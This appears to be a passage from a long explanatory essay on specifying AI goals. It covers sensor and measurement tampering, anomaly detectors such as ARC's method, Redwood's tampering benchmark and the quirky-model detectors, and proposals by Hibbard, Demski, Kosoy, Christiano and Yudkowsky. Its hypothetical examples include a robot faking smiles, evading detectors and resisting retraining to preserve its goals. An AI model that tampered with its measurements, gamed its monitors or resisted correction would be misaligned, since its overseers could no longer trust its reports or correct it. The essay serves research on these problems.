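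A robot that made this match would compute the probability that the file describes a healthy man. It would edit the file but keep its own sensors accurate, because it needs to know what the file says. Hibbard's result would hold for this robot, which never deceives itself. His argument rules out tampering with the part of the causal chain between the matched variable and the agent, but not the part between John Smith and the matched variable. If the match is the note or the label, that unprotected part includes nearly everything the hospital cares about.

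In a later book, *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2015) gave up on describing human values with written rules and proposed that the AI learn them statistically. This creates a new risk that the AI will change the people whose values it is learning. His remedy is a utility function that judges outcomes at one time by the values people hold at another. If the robot drugs Ana into contentment on Tuesday, the outcome still rates poorly by the values she had on Monday. This is a sensible precaution, but the AI also has to find Monday's Ana in its model, and it can make the same mistakes there.

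### Learning the match from examples

Designers could also give the AI examples and let training find the part of its world model that they mean. Demski analysed this idea in *Stable Pointers to Value II* (2018) under the name "model-utility learning". The world model is trained only to predict. Separately, the AI learns a classifier that takes a state of that model, rather than an image, as input and decides whether the state achieves the goal.

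Demski's example is an AI that learns to build bridges. If its classifier worked on camera images, the AI could satisfy it with a video of bridge-building, and trainers couldn't label every such trick in advance. A classifier over the states of the AI's world model should do better. When the AI thinks of a new way to fool the camera, its model of the plan contains a trick and no bridge, so the classifier can reject the plan even if that trick wasn't in its training examples. In principle, the method also handles changes to the model, because the AI retrains the classifier on the original examples whenever the model changes.

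But people labelled those examples, and a good world model includes those people. As with the strawberry and the button, a rival hypothesis therefore fits the examples at least as well as the intended one. Under this hypothesis, "building a bridge" means "what people labelled as building a bridge". Demski uses this to mean only the physical situations that people recorded and labelled as training examples for this particular system, not everything people would call building a bridge. More negative examples can't refute the rival hypothesis, because an example would have to be labelled both positive and negative to count against it. A reader of Demski's post suggested that this might lead to an AI that creates stimuli which would hack the labeller's brain if the labeller were still alive to see them.

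Retraining can cause this even if the first match was right. By the earlier count, if the classifier uses the concept of Ana's health, it takes about 81 bits to account for ten predictable mistakes among 1,000 labels. Suppose the robot's first model contains only a crude picture of the nurse, so that using her judgement instead would take 500 bits to describe how she reads images. Ana's health is the better concept by 419 bits. A year later the robot has a much richer model, which includes the nurse for other reasons, and it needs only 40 bits to refer to her judgement. If it retrains the classifier on the same 1,000 labels, the nurse's judgement becomes the better concept by 41 bits. The goal has moved from Ana's health to the nurse's judgement although nobody changed a label. Freezing the classifier would prevent the move, but the old classifier doesn't work with the new model.

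Demski suggests having people evaluate the hypotheses as well as the examples. They might classify made-up cases, including some from imaginary worlds where nobody is around to judge whether a bridge is being built. For Ana's robot, such a case might be a world in which she is well and there is no nurse, no camera and no label. The intended concept and its rival imply different classifications of this case, so one answer can separate them. But the AI has to describe the imaginary world in terms that people understand, which Demski calls a "pandora's box" of its own.

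### Rewards computed from beliefs

The models in these proposals have variables one can point to. A trained network has an internal state, often thousands of numbers with no names. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and his co-authors adapt Hibbard's idea to this case. They call the agent's summary of its history, containing whatever it needs to predict future observations, its belief state *B*ₜ. This could be a list of probabilities or the internal state of a recurrent network. The reward function takes the belief state as its input:

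*R*ₜ = *R*(*B*ₜ; Θ),

where Θ stands for the settings of the reward function. Observations affect the reward only by changing what the agent believes.

Rewards that depend on an agent's thoughts are rare in reinforcement learning textbooks, though *Reward Function Design* mentions one exception, curiosity, which rewards novelty. The same article argues that such rewards are central to the human brain, where the drives behind friendship and morality seem to rely on a crude reading of the brain's own activity. If so, the human brain is an example of this method, though nobody knows how to copy it.

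Predictive models can store the same belief in different ways. Suppose a robot is 90% confident that Ana is well. One model might store this as (0.9, 0.1), and another might store it in the opposite order, as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function that takes the first number as the probability that she is well gives a reward of 0.9 under the first model and 0.1 under the second. Further training of the predictive model could therefore reverse the robot's goal without changing its belief about Ana.

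How an agent responds to this depends on how it plans. According to Claim 8, an agent that considers how a new predictive model would change its later decisions "may" have an incentive to preserve its current model. Ana's robot might then resist retraining because its successor could want her ill. A matching change to the reward function would also solve the problem, so the robot need not oppose every update. According to Claim 9, an agent that plans as though its present model will make all its future decisions has no incentive to influence the model, either to protect it or to corrupt it, so it will accept even a bad update.

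Both claims assume a fixed reward function and a "private" predictive model, meaning that the agent's beliefs affect the world only through its actions. A well-intentioned design can easily violate privacy. Suppose the hospital displays the robot's beliefs on a screen so that the doctors can monitor it, and they visit Ana more often when the screen shows that she is ill. The robot's beliefs now affect her treatment directly, which gives the robot a reason to influence the model that produces them.

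Everitt and his co-authors say that belief-based rewards solve input tampering, but only if the reward function correctly determines from the belief state whether the agent has completed the task. If it wrongly scores some belief states as success, the agent can earn reward by getting into them, without deceiving itself. For example, a reward function might be trained on the robot's beliefs during ordinary days on the ward. Among all the situations the robot could arrange, a few will produce belief states that are unlike those the function was trained on and that it scores very high. By arranging one of these situations, the robot would receive the reward for Ana being well while knowing that she is ill.

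The agent of Claim 9 leaves its predictive model alone, which is somewhat reassuring. The relation between the world and the agent's beliefs is then stable, so the beliefs can be read, at least in principle. But somebody still has to build a tool to read them, and like ARC's reporter in the SmartVault, that tool might report what the robot believes the nurse would say instead of what the robot believes about Ana.

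The reader also can't extract information that the belief state doesn't contain. Training a model to predict observations gives it an incentive to track Ana's condition only if that condition may affect a later observation. In the gridworld with fake diamonds, the agent can clear its view again, so a good predictor should remember where the real diamonds are. Everitt and his co-authors conclude that a suitable belief-based reward exists there, but this doesn't establish that training would find it. A robot that could permanently keep a recording running in front of its only camera would lose even this incentive to model the patient.

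The reward function could give reward only when the agent's beliefs make it clear that the task is complete. The agent would then have an incentive to produce clear evidence, which is usually what its designers want. On a hospital ward, the rule would also favour patients whose recovery is easy to demonstrate over those with conditions such as back pain, where recovery is harder to demonstrate.

### When no observation reveals the reward

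Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of learning for alignment, asked in *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (2019) when an agent can learn to pursue something it doesn't perceive. People often do this. In her example, Alice, who lives in Dominica, gives money to prevent malaria in Africa and may never see the result.

A goal can be impossible to learn if its reward depends on a hidden state of the environment, as Hibbard allows. Kosoy gives a small example with two hidden states, one with a reward of 1 and one with a reward of 0, that look the same to the agent. The agent has two actions and two hypotheses. On one hypothesis it should always take the first action, and on the other it should always take the second. An agent that considers the hypotheses equally likely can expect 0.5 per step whatever it does, while an agent that knew the truth would get 1. Experience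 will never narrow this gap, even though the agent can switch actions at any time and so has no fatal mistake to avoid.

One way to handle a hidden reward is to replace it with its expected value given the agent's observations, as Hibbard's averaging also does. Kosoy shows that this replacement leaves the expected utility of every policy unchanged, so the agent loses nothing by planning with it. But it hides the failure in the example, where the averaged reward is 0.5 at every step for every action. The agent's regret, its shortfall against an agent that knew the environment from the start, therefore appears to be zero when it is 0.5 per step. A high score on a model-based utility function is thus weak evidence that the agent has found what the function was meant to be about.

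The trouble comes from attaching rewards to states that are mere labels in a model. Kosoy compares this to valuing the welfare of a Flying Spaghetti Monster when the world would look the same whether or not it existed. She instead attaches rewards to "instrumental states", each of which consists of the probabilities of everything the agent might observe under every course of action it might take. If two situations would look alike whatever the agent did, they are the same instrumental state and must have the same reward. A reward function over these states must also be continuous and value a lottery between two states at the average of their values.

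Her first theorem is that for every such reward function there is an experiment that estimates it. The experiment is certain to end, and its result equals, on average, the reward of the state in which it began. Conversely, any experiment of this kind defines a reward function.

The experiment may itself set back the goal. Kosoy imagines a machine whose goal is to make paperclips, using levers that control manipulators inside a closed box of scrap metal. It can open a shutter to look inside, but this makes the manipulators thrash about and ruin the work. The machine should open the shutter occasionally to learn what the levers do, then leave it closed and make paperclips it will never see. One would hope Ana's robot behaves this way when the camera is broken.

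The second theorem limits the regret of an agent that alternates between ordinary work and such experiments. It covers a simpler case, in which the agent sees the whole state but doesn't know what the state is worth. For example, a robot that sorts balls by weight can tell gold balls from silver ones but has to weigh some to learn which metal is heavier. The theorem requires that the experiments take a limited time on average and that the environment contain no traps, meaning mistakes the agent can't undo.

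Because instrumental states are defined by observations and actions, a reward on them keeps its meaning when the agent changes its world model. This avoids the rebinding problem in Hibbard's specifications and Demski's classifier. The designers must still state the reward in these terms. They would probably start with a reward for a particular model where they know what they want, then extend it to all instrumental states. Kosoy considers several ways to extend it, including preferring the simplest extension, but does not settle on one.

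An agent's ability to learn a goal also doesn't determine whether the goal refers to a person or to evidence about her. If the experiment that defines the reward is "look at the camera image", a recording that is already playing when the experiment starts earns the full reward, and the agent will learn this goal very efficiently. The designers would have to choose an experiment that exposes recordings and dolls, perhaps one in which the robot walks to the bed, removes anything in front of the lens and draws blood. Even the best experiment can't distinguish Ana from a substitute that would pass every test the robot could ever perform. Passing every test is much harder than fooling a camera, and few decoys would manage it, but the reward function has to value those that do exactly as much as it values Ana.

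The agent's own destruction is a harder case. Kosoy describes a bodyguard robot that can save a person only by stopping a bullet with its body. Afterwards it will observe nothing, whether the person lives or dies. Both outcomes are therefore the same instrumental state with the same reward, so the robot has no reason to prefer a sacrifice that saves the person to one that doesn't. Kosoy's most promising answer, which she left for future work, is to have the agent consult an outside advisor before doing anything irreversible. The advisor would supply the concern for the person that the robot's reward function cannot express.

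## Tying the goal to the normal cause of a sensor reading

The proposals by Hibbard, Demski and Kosoy all require somebody to specify which states of the robot's model, or which experiments, count as Ana being well. Another family of remedies leaves "Ana" and "well" undefined. The hospital collects cases where it is confident that a smile on camera came from a healthy Ana. When the robot's model predicts a new smile, a program checks whether that smile would come about in the same way. The robot can then pursue smiles that have their normal cause without anyone specifying that cause.

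ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* develops this idea for the diamond in the SmartVault. A diamond appears on camera as a very specific pattern, in which millions of pixels fit together, different cameras show consistent views, and the stone looks the same from frame to frame. Normally this happens because light keeps reflecting off a stable arrangement of atoms. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the image still doesn't change, but now because the robber studied the diamond and made something that reflects light the same way. A predictor that models the robbery computes the two cases differently, even though it predicts the same footage for both.

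### Gliders in the Game of Life

The method is easier to follow in a simpler world, such as the Game of Life. This is an infinite grid of cells, each alive or dead, that changes step by step according to fixed rules. A glider is a pattern of five live cells that, in empty space, reappears every four steps one square further along a diagonal.

In ARC's *Finding gliders in the game of life*, scientists observe the grid through two sensors, A and B, 25 cells apart on a diagonal. Each sensor fires when its cell is alive. The scientists don't know the rules and have never seen a glider. Each sensor fires on 0.1% of steps, so if they were independent, B would fire exactly 100 steps after A on 0.001 × 0.001, or 0.0001%, of steps. This "A-B pattern" actually occurs on 0.01% of steps, a hundred times as often. The scientists suspect that an object travels from A to B, and they name it a glider.

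The scientists train a model to reproduce the sensor readings. Suppose the model fills a large grid at random with 10% of cells alive, runs the rules for 1,000 steps and outputs what happened at the two sensors. It simulates gliders, but no part of it is labeled "glider". To find the gliders, they look for an explanation of why the model produces so many A-B patterns.

The explanations are heuristic arguments, which treat events as independent until there is a reason not to. The crudest one treats every cell as independent at every step. It estimates that the share of live cells falls from 10% to 5% to about 0.75%, and it predicts no connection between A and B. To account for the excess, the search has to add a sequence of events:

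1. The starting grid contains a glider at a given place with probability of about 0.004%. (A glider takes four shapes in turn, each with five live cells, and 4 × 0.1⁵ = 0.00004.)
2. The cells in its path are probably empty.
3. If so, the rules carry it through A and, 100 steps later, through B.

This argument implies that A-B patterns occur on about 0.004% of steps. That estimate is still too low by a factor of 2.5, but the one that assumed independence was too low by a factor of 100.

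The explanation refers to two events inside the model, the appearance of a glider's five cells and the absence of anything in its way. For a new A-B pattern, a program can check whether both events occurred. When a reader of the post asked whether the scientists would have to understand how the grid works, paulfchristiano (2022) answered that they need not understand the explanation at all, although their method has to examine the model's internals.

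A realistic model contains several causes of A-B patterns. The rates below are ARC's illustrative figures, and the shares are calculated from them. An acorn is another small pattern that expands as it develops.

| Cause of the A-B pattern | Share of steps | Share of A-B patterns | Share of the excess over chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A glider travels from A to B | 0.004% | 97.5% | 99.975% |
| Both sensors fire by coincidence | 0.0001% | 2.4% | 0% |
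| An acorn expands between the sensors | 0.000001% | 0.02% | 0.025% |

The scientists require an acceptable explanation to account for at least 99.9% of the excess. They flag a new pattern if any acceptable explanation fails to cover it. They flag a pattern caused by an acorn because they can delete acorns from the explanation and still account for 99.975% of the excess. They can't delete gliders, so a pattern caused by an ordinary glider passes. They need to explain the excess rather than the patterns themselves because gliders cause only 97.5% of the patterns. An explanation of 99.9% of the patterns would have to include coincidences, which would then pass as normal.

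The test also needs a limit on how the scientists may narrow an explanation. Otherwise they could take any new case, pick an irrelevant detail of it that is rare in the trusted data, such as one distant cell being alive, and restrict the explanation to runs without that detail. The restricted explanation would still cover almost all the trusted data but not the new case, so the test would flag every new case. ARC hopes to prevent this by starting from a single explanation that doesn't include the detail and letting the scientists only remove parts of it.

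### The general method

Mechanistic anomaly detection applies the same test to any trained model. It takes three inputs:

- a function *f* that runs the model and computes a number from its output, such as how clearly the predicted image shows Ana smiling
- a set *D* of trusted cases
- a new case *x*\*

The method compares the reasons why *f* varies across *D* with the reasons why *f*(*x*\*) differs from the average of *f* on *D*. It outputs the share of that difference that the normal reasons explain, and flags *x*\* if the share is low. Unlike ordinary anomaly detection, which flags strange inputs, this method can flag a familiar-looking input if the model handles it in an unusual way. A strange input can pass if the model handles it as usual.

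In the simplest version, a good reading can come about for *N* separate reasons with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*_N. The designers choose a small number ε that is larger than the total probability of bad reasons, such as tampering, in the trusted cases. A set *S* of reasons is "plausibly good" if

Σ *p*ₖ (over the reasons in *S*) ≥ (1 − ε)(*p*₁ + … + *p*_N).

For a new case, the method tests the reading against the plausibly good set that explains it worst. A robot that plans with this method chooses only actions whose good readings pass this test.

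Suppose 60% of Ana's trusted smiles followed recovery without drugs, 39.95% followed an antibiotic and 0.05% followed a rare operation. With ε at 0.1%, the set that leaves out the operation still covers 99.95% of the smiles, so the method will flag her next smile after that operation, even though the hospital has seen it work. ARC considers such false alarms mild and manageable.

Mistakes in the trusted cases are more serious. If 1% of them are the nurse's mistakes about Ana under her blanket, an explanation must include the blanket to reach 99.9%, so the blanket counts as a normal cause and the robot may use it. Raising ε above 1% would exclude the blanket, but it would also exclude every real cure that accounts for less than 1% of the trusted cases.

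In the grid, we could find the explanation because we already knew about gliders. For a large network, even the definition of an explanation is unsettled. ARC doesn't expect anyone to prove from a network's weights that it will predict a stable diamond, so it wants something weaker than a proof. It mentions heuristic arguments and causal scrubbing, a technique from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, as possible bases. It also concedes that there is a good chance no method can find the explanations. It remains optimistic partly because, in the examples where its own search fails, training apparently couldn't produce an honest reporter even from correct labels, so any other approach would face the same obstacle. In an overview of its research, ARC lists mechanistic anomaly detection as an "optional" ingredient.

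### Ana's smile and the new treatment

If a familiar treatment cures Ana and she smiles, the normal explanation applies and the method does not flag the smile. If the robot gives her a drug that only relaxes her face, the method should flag the smile, because in the trusted cases her expression depended on how she felt. It should also flag a replayed video, since the camera would no longer be recording light from her face.

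Now suppose the robot discovers a treatment that no doctor has tried, and it works. The method flags this smile too, because the normal explanation covers what led to the trusted smiles, which includes the old treatments but not the new one. The same thing happens in the Game of Life with a glider gun, a structure that emits one glider after another. Each glider is real, but the test flags it as an anomaly because it didn't come from the random starting grid. In the vault, a model trained on nights without robbery attempts may flag a clever defence against a robber as readily as a hacked camera.

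Yudkowsky's conservatism has a similar drawback, though mechanistic anomaly detection is less restrictive. With anomaly detection, the robot could still choose and time familiar treatments better than any doctor, even by reasoning nobody could follow, as long as the smile came about in the usual way. But it couldn't introduce a new way of making people well.

ARC proposes to fix this with a second sensor. Suppose the hospital has a thermometer as well as the camera, and the method now explains why the two readings tend to agree. In the trusted cases they agree because both depend on Ana's condition. The new test also requires an acceptable explanation to account for each reading separately in the new case. Among these explanations, the method again looks for one that fails to account for the agreement.

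When the new treatment cures Ana, only her being well can account for her smile and her temperature. Every acceptable explanation already includes the link from her being well to the agreement between the readings, so the agreement has its normal cause and the method accepts the smile. If the robot instead relaxes her face and cools the thermometer, an explanation can include each trick as the cause of one reading but leave out any link from the tricks to the agreement, since the tricks played almost no part in the trusted cases. The agreement then has no normal cause, and the method flags it, even though a single robot performed both tricks.

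| What happens | Camera only | Camera and thermometer |
|---|---|---|
| A familiar treatment cures Ana | passes | passes |
| A drug relaxes her face, and the robot cools the thermometer | flagged | flagged |
| The robot replays a video and cools the thermometer | flagged | flagged |
| A new treatment cures her | flagged | should pass |

The last entry is a hope, since ARC isn't sure the proposal works, or even what it means to explain a correlation in a single case.

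The proposal ties the goal to the latest common cause of the readings, so the choice of sensors determines what the goal refers to. If the hospital used two cameras, the latest common cause of their images would be Ana's smile, and the drug that relaxes her face would satisfy the goal. A camera and a sensor that tracks how she moves both respond to pain, so a strong painkiller might satisfy the goal while her infection spread. The hospital has to find sensors whose readings have her being well as their latest common cause. This is easier than defining "well", but the hospital could get it subtly wrong just as easily.

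Unlike Kosoy's rewards, the method can also distinguish Ana from a substitute that would pass every test. An explanation concerns how the readings come about, so it can differ between a person and a perfect copy if the robot's model represents the replacement. ARC concludes that an atom-for-atom replica of a strawberry would not count as a strawberry, and that an AI asked to move a person across a room could not do so by killing them and building a copy on the other side.

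A strawberry smashed in transit and carefully rebuilt would not count either, which is less reassuring. Much of surgery involves damaging a body and then repairing it. If the trusted cases included no operations, the method might treat a patient who had recovered from one as a fake. ARC says that whether the rebuilt strawberry counts depends on how people define a strawberry and what they take as the observations, so people would still have to do some of the defining that the method was supposed to avoid.

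### The measurement-tampering benchmark

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues at Redwood Research, 2023) presents the first test of these ideas on language models. Each of its four datasets pairs one real outcome with several measurements of it.

| Dataset | Real outcome | Measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | A Python list still contains a diamond object | The list's greatest shine, greatest hardness and printed contents |
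| Generated stories | An AI in a story earns a required profit | The bank's website, a call to the bank, the transaction records |
| Text properties | A text meets a stated condition | Whether an edited version contains positive emotions, predictions and a film reference |
| Function correctness | A short program is correct | Five to ten test results |

In one diamond example, the robber takes the diamond and leaves a rock that is just as hard. Other code has already made the vault report a high shine and print the word "Diamond". All three measurements are positive, but the diamond is gone. Roger and his co-authors call this a fake positive, as opposed to a real positive, in which the diamond is present.

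The trusted examples are easy ones in which every measurement is correct. The untrusted examples are harder, and some of them are unlabeled fake positives. The diamond data had 5,000 trusted and 20,000 untrusted examples, and 10% of the untrusted ones were fake positives. The researchers first trained a language model to predict the measurements, then tried to turn it into a detector. They scored each detector by AUROC, which is how often it ranks a randomly chosen real positive above a randomly chosen fake one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

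The most successful technique used examples in which tampering had falsified only some of the measurements. When measurements contradict each other, someone has probably interfered. The researchers trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to separate these examples from trusted ones. They hoped it would also recognise tampering that falsified every measurement. In Ana's ward, this would mean learning from the days when the robot faked the smile but not the thermometer reading.

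They tried three other techniques:

- A "dirtiness" probe learns to separate trusted positives from untrusted ones, in case the fakes look least like the trusted examples.
- Concept erasure removes the direction in the model's activity that encodes "all measurements are positive", then trains a probe on the trusted examples with what is left.
- Exclusion fine-tuning trains the model to predict whether all measurements are positive, but leaves out the untrusted positives, so that the model has less reason to connect signs of tampering with that prediction.

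On the diamond data, the probe for botched tampering scored 0.93, the dirtiness probe 0.91 and exclusion fine-tuning 0.89. The researchers' ideal detector was a probe trained on the true outcomes. They write in one place that four techniques come close to this ideal on the diamond data, but in another that none does. On the stories, the ideal probe was nearly perfect, and the best technique, again the probe for botched tampering, scored far below it. The same probe beat the simple baselines on text properties but also fell short of the ideal. On function correctness, no technique beat the baselines, possibly because a program that passes only some of its tests is usually just wrong, so inconsistent test results don't indicate tampering.

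The diamond scores also give little support to the theory behind the techniques. Exclusion fine-tuning was supposed to work by exploiting a common reason for the measurements, as ARC had suggested. A version without the step meant to do this scored 0.90, slightly higher than the full version. Replacing the code's keywords and symbols with arbitrary letters barely changed the results, which suggests that the models relied mostly on patterns in the data rather than on understanding the code.

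The benchmark only partly tests whether a detector can recognise harmless new causes. Its real positives include unfamiliar code that leaves the diamond in place. But the researchers removed from the diamond test data every case in which the diamond was safe and a measurement would have been positive even without the diamond. These cases were about half of the data they generated. An equivalent case would be a robot that cures Ana and also plays the recording.

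The researchers also wrote the tampering by hand, so no AI tried to evade the detectors. At the threshold Roger and colleagues set, the best diamond probe let through 3.8% of the fakes. That rate seems good for a fixed set of examples, but a robot that could generate 1,000 comparable ways to tamper would find about 38 that pass, and training it to satisfy the detector would teach it to prefer those.

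### Later results

Another line of experiments uses models that switch between two ways of answering. In December 2023, the research group EleutherAI published models trained to answer accurately when a prompt began with "Alice" and to follow an unreliable rule when it began with "Bob". A detector trained only on Alice prompts had to recognise when the model was using Bob's rule, and the first results were strong.

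They were partly an artefact, because a detector could do well just by noticing that the name wasn't Alice, as Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) pointed out in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. They replaced each of the two names with 16 of the same type. The detectors learned from the easiest quarter of the questions with four of the Alice-like names, and were tested on the hardest quarter with twelve other names of each type. With the added names, detection improved on only one task and got much worse on several.

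The table gives the average AUROC over all the detectors they tried, for four of the ten tasks.

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.864 | 0.932 |
| Squaring | 0.962 | 0.971 |
| City populations | 0.909 | 0.494 |
| Sentiment | 0.488 | 0.528 |

The population result is hard to interpret because all the correct answers were "true" for the easy Alice questions and "false" for the hard ones. The failure on sentiment is more informative, since the models had clearly learned to answer differently for the two types of name. No detector worked on every model and task. Results were worse overall on Llama, the more capable model, though two models are too few to establish a trend.

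Using several detectors at once may not help much. Johnston and colleagues found that the scores of detectors based on the models' internal activity had correlations of 0.97 and 0.99, so these detectors would mostly miss the same cases. Detectors that measured how parts of the network affected the answer were more independent, with a correlation of 0.60, but simply combining the two types brought no improvement. Most of these detectors measure how far the network's activity is from its usual range, which is a crude substitute for an explanation. Their failures are therefore stronger evidence against this substitute than against ARC's original idea, which still needs a way to find explanations.

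Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) report a more encouraging result in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*. Their method, ACE, continues Aligned AI's work on HappyFaces and likewise aims for a set of classifiers that all fit the labelled examples. It finds the unlabelled new cases where the classifiers already disagree most, and trains them to disagree there more confidently. On Ana's ward, one classifier might come to track her health and the other the image. ACE performed competitively on the Redwood benchmark without using any measurements from the untrusted examples.

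The method requires a guess about how often the two concepts give different answers in the new cases. Across six other datasets, a version that assumed at least 10% did best when the true rate was 10%, while a version that assumed at least 50% did poorly whenever the true rate was lower. A person still has to pick the right classifier. The nurse could do this by going to Ana's room when the two classifiers disagree, as long as the robot hasn't prepared for her visit.

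## Tying the goal to the people who caused the AI or its data

A third family of remedies makes the goal refer to whoever fills a specified role in the causal history of the AI or its data. Just as mechanistic anomaly detection traces a smile on camera back to its usual cause, these remedies trace the robot's code, instructions or training labels back to people who helped cause them.

In Ana's ward, the pointer would run from the robot to the nurse who set it up, and from the nurse to the patients she cares about. Nobody has to define "Ana" or "well" for the robot, because the nurse already has both concepts. But the designers have to describe the nurse's place in the robot's causal history precisely enough to exclude her keyboard, her notes and her employer.

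### Statements as evidence about a target

The oldest of these proposals is in Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001). Under "external reference semantics", the AI's goal is a set of hypotheses about something outside the AI. What the programmers type is evidence about that thing, and they can be wrong about it.

In his example, the AI starts out 90% sure that X is "Friendly", his word for behaviour that benefits people. It also has a model of its programmers, who usually confirm that a Friendly thing is Friendly, nearly always object to an unFriendly one, and seldom make mistakes. He counts what happens in 100,000 possible worlds:

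| The programmer says | Worlds where X is Friendly | Worlds where it isn't | Chance that X is Friendly |
|---|---|---|---|
| "X is Friendly" | 72,000 | 100 | 99.86% |
| "X is unFriendly" | 9 | 9,000 | 0.10% |
| nothing | 17,991 | 900 | 95.24% |

A single statement from these programmers is nearly conclusive evidence, though the AI never treats it as true by definition. Their silence is slight evidence of approval, because they are more likely to comment on bad things than on good ones.

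Yudkowsky compares three ways an AI could represent its target. If it aims at whatever its memory stores under the label "Friendliness", it can succeed by replacing the contents with something easier. An AI that aims at a fixed description has no reason to replace the description, but has a reason to stop the programmers from correcting it. He favours an AI that aims at what the description approximates. If a plan has a 90% chance of fitting the description, and the description has a 90% chance of being right, the plan has an 81% chance of achieving the real target. The AI then has a reason to keep asking, because a better description would lead to better plans.

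The AI searches for the target by reasoning backwards from the typed words to the programmers' beliefs, and then to what those beliefs are about, but it could stop too early. Yudkowsky warns that unless designers are very careful, goals with probabilities attached will become "mere proxies" for whatever events can adjust them. In one of his imagined dialogues, a programmer keeps correcting an AI. The AI concludes that its real goal must be his satisfaction with its goals, and tries to rewire his brain.

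As with the strawberry and the button, the programmers' beliefs predict their statements at least as well as the truth does. External reference semantics therefore describes how an AI with the right referent should learn about it, but doesn't ensure that the AI has that referent.

The AI's trust in its programmers also has a limit. Suppose there is a 5% chance that they would call X Friendly whatever the facts. Hearing them call X Friendly then makes the AI only 99.2% sure that it is, and the chance of error is nearly six times what it was in the table. The programmers can't fix this by adding that they are reliable, since unreliable programmers would add that too. Writing the assurance into the source code wouldn't help either, because the AI would eventually realize who wrote the code. Yudkowsky accepts the limit as unavoidable.

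### A person defined by a recording

*A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) replaced the continuing conversation with a single definition. "Indirect normativity" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for specifying a way of arriving at values instead of listing them. In outline, researchers record a person's inputs and outputs, such as questions on a screen and typed replies. The definition is based on what the simplest programs that reproduce this recording would output in a hypothetical situation where the person has an enormously powerful computer and as much time to think as they want. The utility function that the person writes down becomes the AI's goal.

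The AI searches for a program that reproduces the recording it is given. It should return a model of the nurse's judgement, but the recording is of her keystrokes. One program that reproduces them describes the nurse's mind. Another contains the laws of physics and the location, in space and time, of the socket her keyboard plugs into. The second program may be much shorter, because specifying a location takes fewer bits than describing a brain.

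Under that program, "what the nurse would reply" means "what would arrive at this socket". The two usually agree, but the socket also receives typos from a sticking key and anything someone else types at her desk. An occasional error matters little in an afternoon's work but could matter a great deal in a hypothetical deliberation lasting centuries. The shortest program might even place the socket inside a simulation run by someone who wants to choose the utility function.

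Christiano offered his definition as the first precise goal he knew of that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions. He didn't consider it an adequate solution.

### Looking for the agent behind the AI

In Kosoy's proposal, the AI starts from its own existence and tries to infer who caused it, so no recording is needed. She first called the method "precursor detection, classification and assistance", or PreDCA, and has since renamed it twice, most recently as "Computational Superimitation". The fullest description is in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (Kosoy, 2023), where she calls the approach informal and fairly speculative.

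The AI is given a prior over hypotheses about the whole universe, each of which describes the AI as one program among many. For each hypothesis, it carries out four steps:

1. It works out which programs the universe is running. To test a program, it supposes that the program gave a different output and asks whether the world would then look different.
2. It works out which of those programs are agents.
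3. It identifies one of the agents as the user.
4. It infers the user's utility function.

The AI then chooses the policy with the highest expected utility across all the hypotheses. It evaluates the outcome under each hypothesis using the utility function of the user in that hypothesis.

In the early version, an agent was a precursor if it could have prevented the AI from existing by behaving differently. This definition covers the nurse who switched on the robot, but also her parents, the hospital's treasurer and anyone who could have cut off the electricity. Kosoy therefore added a test of closeness. The user sits in a room with the AI, sees everything it prints and appears on its camera, so the two form a short causal loop that the AI shares with no other agent.

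Steps 2 and 4 use a measure of how well an agent *G* serves a utility function *U*:

*g* = −log₂ P(*U*(*π*) ≥ *U*(*G*)).

Here *π* is a policy picked at random, *U*(*π*) is the utility if the agent followed *π*, and *U*(*G*) is the utility from what the agent actually does. If only one random policy in 1,024 does as well as the agent, *g* is 10 bits. The probability that *U* is the agent's real utility function is proportional to 2^(*g* − *K*), where *K* is the number of bits needed to describe *U*.

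This can separate a person's goal from the evidence for it. Suppose one random policy in 2¹⁰⁰ leaves patients as healthy as the nurse does, and "patients are well" takes 40 bits to describe, for a difference of 60 bits. "The notes say that patients are well" might take only 35 bits, but the nurse is not very good at achieving it, because she often writes down bad news when she could write "well" every time and go home. If one random policy in 2⁷⁰ matches her on this goal, the difference is 35 bits. Her notes are therefore the less likely goal by a factor of 2²⁵, or about 34 million, and her honest reports of bad news count as evidence that she cares about the patients.

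The robot must know what the nurse would do in situations nobody has observed, so the proposal represents her as a program rather than a record of behaviour. Kosoy asks where such a program begins and ends. Its inputs and outputs might be light on the retina and muscle contractions, signals at the surface of the brain, or something that includes inner speech. If designers attach sensors to the user's muscles, she asks, will the AI learn "a 'pointer' to muscles, or a pointer to the sensors?" She answers that the AI should look for an agent, and a sensor is not one. She doesn't know where the method would place the program's boundary in a real human.

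The AI could also make mistakes because it looks for agents. Kosoy warns that the room must contain no agent besides the user, or the result could resemble *The Fly*, a film in which a machine merges a scientist with an insect. In the simplest version, the AI discards any hypothesis in which it finds several users or none, so it might discard the true hypothesis if a doctor stood next to the nurse.

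Readers have found problems in the mathematics. A utility function that rewards "behaving exactly like this nurse" fits her perfectly, and a similar one could be written for anyone. Kosoy's measure blocks this by sampling policies at random, favoring simple ones, so that the fit gains no more bits than the description requires. But this also means that no agent can score higher than the length of its own program. A commenter on *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* pointed out that a short program that searches very thoroughly for good actions could be a powerful agent and still score low. Kosoy agreed, and expects a realistic measure to take computing time into account.

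Kosoy had also conjectured that a perfect agent's behaviour determines its utility function almost uniquely. Another reader asked about changing the function only in situations the agent never enters, such as a strange Go position that good players avoid. Kosoy conceded that the conjecture was false as stated and suggested repairs.

The AI must also separate what real people want from the mistakes they make. *A short critique of Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA* argues that human biases may be too numerous and systematic for even a very capable method to distinguish from values. If every nurse on the ward neglects patients who don't complain, the AI may infer that neglecting them is part of the goal.

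*Infra-Bayesian physicalism* sets out the underlying theory. Kosoy's own strongest objection there was that the theory restricts what an agent can value. Such an agent could not count the running of a computation as bad, whereas people think some things, such as suffering, are worse than nothing. She has since reported a seemingly satisfactory solution.

### A file that leads to an answer

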